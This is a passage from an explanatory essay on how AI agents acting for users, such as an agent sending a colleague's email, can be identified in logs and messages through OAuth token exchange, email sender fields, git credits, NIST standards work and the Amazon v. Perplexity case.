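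Many agents connect through OAuth instead, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may access your email. Ruth keeps her password to herself, and an authorization server gives the agent's software an access token, which the mail server accepts in place of a password. The token can include an ID for the software that requested it, so the log may contain some trace of the agent. But the ID only identifies the application, where Ruth may write some emails herself and leave others to the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that an agent's requests often look the same as the user's own in a service's logs.

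### Two tokens for the same email

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the standard that can separate Ruth's identity from her agent's. It lets software trade one token for another, and it describes two arrangements. In impersonation, the software receives some of the user's rights, and nobody can tell it from the user wherever those rights apply. In what the standard calls delegation, the software keeps its own identity and acts openly as the user's representative. "Delegated identity" is a clearer name for the second arrangement, since Ruth delegates the task in both.

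With delegated identity, Ruth's email could go out like this:

1. Ruth signs in and authorises the agent. The authorization server issues a token about her, the subject token, which can include a statement that this agent may act for her.
2. The agent proves its own identity and gets a second token, the actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new one that it can use to send email.
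4. The authorization server checks both tokens, confirms that the agent may act for Ruth, and issues a new token containing both names.
5. The agent presents the new token to the mail server along with the reply to Daniel. The mail server checks the token, sends the email and records both names.

If the agent sends only Ruth's token in step 3, delegated identity is impossible, and the new token will look something like this:

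```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "company-mail",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "scope": "send-email"
}
```

Here "iss" is the server that issued the token, "aud" is the service that should accept it, "sub" is the subject, whose rights the token carries, and "scope" is what its holder may do. (A real token would also have an expiry time and usually a digital signature.) If the agent sends both tokens, the server can issue this one instead:

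```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "company-mail",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "scope": "send-email",
  "act": { "sub": "ruth-scheduling-agent" }
}
```

The "act" entry, short for "actor", is the only difference. Jones and colleagues let each organisation decide whether its server adds the entry, even when an agent sends both tokens. A company can therefore use token exchange and still have logs in which agents look like their users.

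The entry also lets the mail server treat the agent differently from Ruth, for instance by holding the agent's messages to people outside the company. In Ruth's case, though, the most useful restriction would have been to let the agent save drafts but not send them. The company could have put that restriction in the "scope" of either token, so it did not need a separate identity to prevent the mistake.

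A token also doesn't prove that the agent it names sent the message. Anyone who has an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, so if a thief sent an email with a stolen one, the log would name Ruth's agent as the sender. NIST recommends short-lived tokens and describes a method that ties a token to a secret key, so that a stolen copy doesn't work without the key.

### Who would see the agent's name

The mail server receives the token, but Daniel sees only the email, so he won't know about the agent unless the email also names it.

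Long before AI agents, the standard email format had a "From" field for the author's address and a separate "Sender" field for the address of whoever sent the message for them. The standard gives the example of a secretary sending a message for someone else. Some mail programs display this as one person writing "on behalf of" another. These fields suit an email that Ruth dictated better than one her agent composed, because "From" would still present her as the author of a promise she had never read.

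What each person sees depends on how the company sets up its mail system, but the likely results are:

| | Token names only Ruth | Token names Ruth and the agent | Email also names the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server's log | Ruth | The agent, for Ruth | The agent, for Ruth |
| Daniel's inbox | Ruth | Ruth | The agent, on behalf of Ruth |
| Ruth's sent mail | Looks like her other emails | Looks like her other emails, unless her mail program uses the log | Can show the agent as sender |

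In the middle column, an administrator can find out what happened, but Ruth and Daniel know no more than before. Ruth has good reason to want her sent mail to show who wrote what, since she may not remember a week later.

### Mailboxes, credits and second reviewers

A simpler separation is to give the agent its own mailbox, as OpenAI plans to do for its Dots agents. Daniel would then see an unfamiliar address, and Ruth could read everything the agent had sent. If the agent has to use Ruth's address, a line such as "sent by AI" can warn Daniel, but it is only text that someone can delete, and the mail server can't rely on it to decide what the agent may do. Neither a separate address nor a label would show Daniel whether Ruth had read the email. A note such as "Ruth has not seen this message" would be more useful to him than the name of the software.

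Programmers have a similar convention. Git, the most widely used system for recording changes to code, stores an author and a committer for each change, and these can be different people. Programmers also often credit a co-author in the change's description, and some coding agents, including Claude Code, have added themselves as co-authors by default. Users can remove this credit, and it doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote or whether anyone checked it.

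Giving a coding agent its own account can weaken review. Many teams require someone other than the author to approve a change. If an agent works under a programmer's account, this rule stops the programmer from approving its code. If the agent has its own account, the programmer who assigned the task looks like an independent reviewer, and nobody else may look at the result. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in 2025, it addressed this by not letting developers approve changes they had requested from the agent.

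How much a second reviewer helps depends on the error. If each reviewer has a probability p of finding it, and they check independently, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)²

At the rates in Dissanayake's experiment, two reviewers would find the billing defect about 94 per cent of the time but the timetable defect only about 16 per cent. A second reviewer is also likely to help less if each assumes the other is checking carefully.

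### Progress on standards

South argues that agents should stop impersonating users and adopt delegated identity. According to the white paper, existing standards work well when an agent uses several tools within one organisation, as Ruth's does, but difficulties begin when agents work across organisations or for long periods without the user.

In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, how to link its identity to a person's, and how to keep logs of its actions that nobody can secretly alter. They proposed to build working examples from commercial products and publish a practical guide. They limited the project to agents inside organisations, where there is more control over what agents can reach,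 and left agents belonging to individuals for a possible later stage. The project would therefore cover an agent working in Ruth's work mailbox but not one she uses for her own shopping.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published guidance on parts of the problem. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations protect tokens from attackers, and on 27 October it followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the responses and still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

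### Agents, teams and websites that don't fit

**Agents that call other agents** are harder to record. Suppose Ruth's scheduling agent asks a booking agent to reserve a room. RFC 8693 lets one "act" entry contain another, so a token can name Ruth as the subject, the booking agent as the current actor and the scheduling agent as an earlier one. But the room system is allowed to consider only Ruth and the booking agent when it decides whether to accept the booking, and the scheduling agent is listed just for information.

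Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues point out in their draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) that the standard has no shared rules for preserving or checking such a chain. They propose six ways to do it, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. McGuinness's draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) is intended to make different kinds of token describe actors consistently.

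Stopping a chain is also difficult. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Ruth disconnects her agent, the booking agent may still be able to use its own token until that token expires. South suggests limiting both how long an agent can use a token and how many times. With a token limited to one booking, the agent could not make twenty, even if Ruth's decision took an hour to reach the room system.

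**Agents that serve several people** don't fit a token that names only one person. Suppose Ruth's team shares an agent in a chat channel. A colleague tells it to settle the March date, and it finds a free day in Ruth's calendar and emails Daniel. The token can name either the colleague who gave the order or Ruth, whose calendar the agent used, so the record leaves one of them out. The agent might also repeat something from Ruth's calendar to a colleague who isn't allowed to see it. South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents.

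**Services that recognise only human accounts** cannot record which agent acted. A company can send its agents' requests through a gateway that records who acted and then forwards each request with an ordinary password or key. The company's log is then accurate, but the outside service still records the request as a person's. When an agent clicks and types in the user's browser, the site can hardly distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

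The Web Bot Auth proposal would let agents attach a cryptographic signature to their requests to websites. The signature would identify the company that runs the agent, which would help a site distinguish a known shopping assistant from an anonymous bot. It would not show that a customer had authorised a particular purchase. NIST reports that work on linking an agent's credentials to a consumer's identity is at an early stage. It expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is also easy to use.

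### Amazon v. Perplexity

One such website, Amazon, is at the centre of a lawsuit over Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Campbell (2026) reports in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* that the dispute became public in November 2025. Amazon argued that such agents should operate openly and that shops should be free to refuse them. Perplexity replied that its assistant acts with the customer's permission and that companies should not discriminate against customers because of the AI they choose.

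Amazon won a preliminary injunction that stopped Perplexity's AI shopping agent from buying things on Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August 2026. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In the court's view, it is the user who accesses the site, through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

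Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling ended only the temporary ban. The lawsuit was still going on in August (Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026).

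On this view, a customer who sends an agent to a shop has gone there themselves, which matches what Amazon's records would show if the agent used the customer's login. A court could accept this view and still require the agent to identify itself. The view also leaves open who should pay if the agent buys the wrong thing.

### Whether agents should have to identify themselves

The main argument for disclosure is that other people need to know how far they can rely on what an agent tells them. If Daniel had known that no person had checked the date, he might have rung Ruth before telling twelve people to keep the 14th free. A shop that knows an agent is placing an order can ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase. Disclosure may also benefit agents' users. South observes that websites increasingly block automated visitors, and that well-behaved agents may be locked out along with malicious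 ones unless they can prove who they are.

Privacy is a reason for caution. If Ruth's personal agent used the same identity with her bank, her pharmacy and the companies where she applied for jobs, anyone who combined their records could learn a great deal about her. South describes this as a deep tension, because the traceability that allows audits also allows tracking.

Companies could also use disclosure to discriminate. South expects that identification could lead to a two-tier web, in which trusted agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Large companies' agents would probably qualify as trusted more easily than one that somebody runs at home. A shop might refuse agents that compare prices, or show them worse offers. Someone who uses an agent because they cannot see a screen or use a keyboard would have to disclose the agent every time they bought something, even if they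 kept the reason private.

Some of these objections apply only to disclosure to outsiders. Ruth's company can keep a full record of what her agent does without identifying the agent to every website. South also describes cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove it had permission to do something without revealing its identity. A shop, for example, may need to know only that a customer has authorised the purchase. These methods are hard to combine with existing standards, though. Daniel has a stronger case for disclosure, because he is about to act on a promise that he would otherwise assume Ruth had made.

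### Whether a separate identity changes users

The OAuth standard and NIST's concept paper cover records and permissions. They do not measure whether giving an agent its own identity changes how users feel about it or how carefully they check its work. Experiments on related questions give some hints.

On Wegner's account, Ruth should feel less like the author of an email with the agent's name on it, because the name points to another likely cause. The comparator model predicts little change, since she makes no movement to send the email under either name. The effect on checking is also uncertain, because Khojah's reviewers spent longer on code with an AI label but may not have found more faults. A separate mailbox could help by making the agent's emails easy for Ruth to find and read, if she has the time.

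People would probably name the AI more often, as Draxler's participants did when they could pick it from a menu. But naming an agent lets people blame it as well as credit it, and Ruth could point to the sender's name as proof that the mistake had nothing to do with her.

The experiments on blame suggest that other people might partly accept this, so a clear record could shift blame from Ruth to her agent. That would be fair if the agent had ignored her instructions, and would protect her from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But if she had told the agent to keep things moving and never looked at what it sent, she would get too little of the blame.

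However, a shared login makes another kind of disowning easier. If Ruth and her agent both send email as "ruth", she can write a rude message herself and blame the agent, and nobody could prove otherwise from the log. With separate identities, she can disown only what the agent actually sent. Separate identities should therefore reduce false denials, but they may increase denials that are true but evasive.

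A company could make evasion harder by recording more than two names. If the log also included the agent's instruction, the limits Ruth had set and whether she had opened the message, Daniel could ask her why an agent with permission to confirm dates had no rule about trainers. The "act" entry in a token identifies the agent but includes none of these details. For Baum and colleagues' idea that users owe an account of what their agents do, the instruction matters much more than the agent's name.

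Researchers could test how a separate identity affects users by giving people the same agent and the same emails, including some with planted errors, and independently varying whether the user and the recipient see the agent named as sender. Seeing the agent's name could remind Ruth to check, but knowing that Daniel can see it could make her less careful because she feels her own reputation is no longer at stake. The researchers would need to count the errors people caught before the emails went out and the people who put things right afterwards when doing so took effort.
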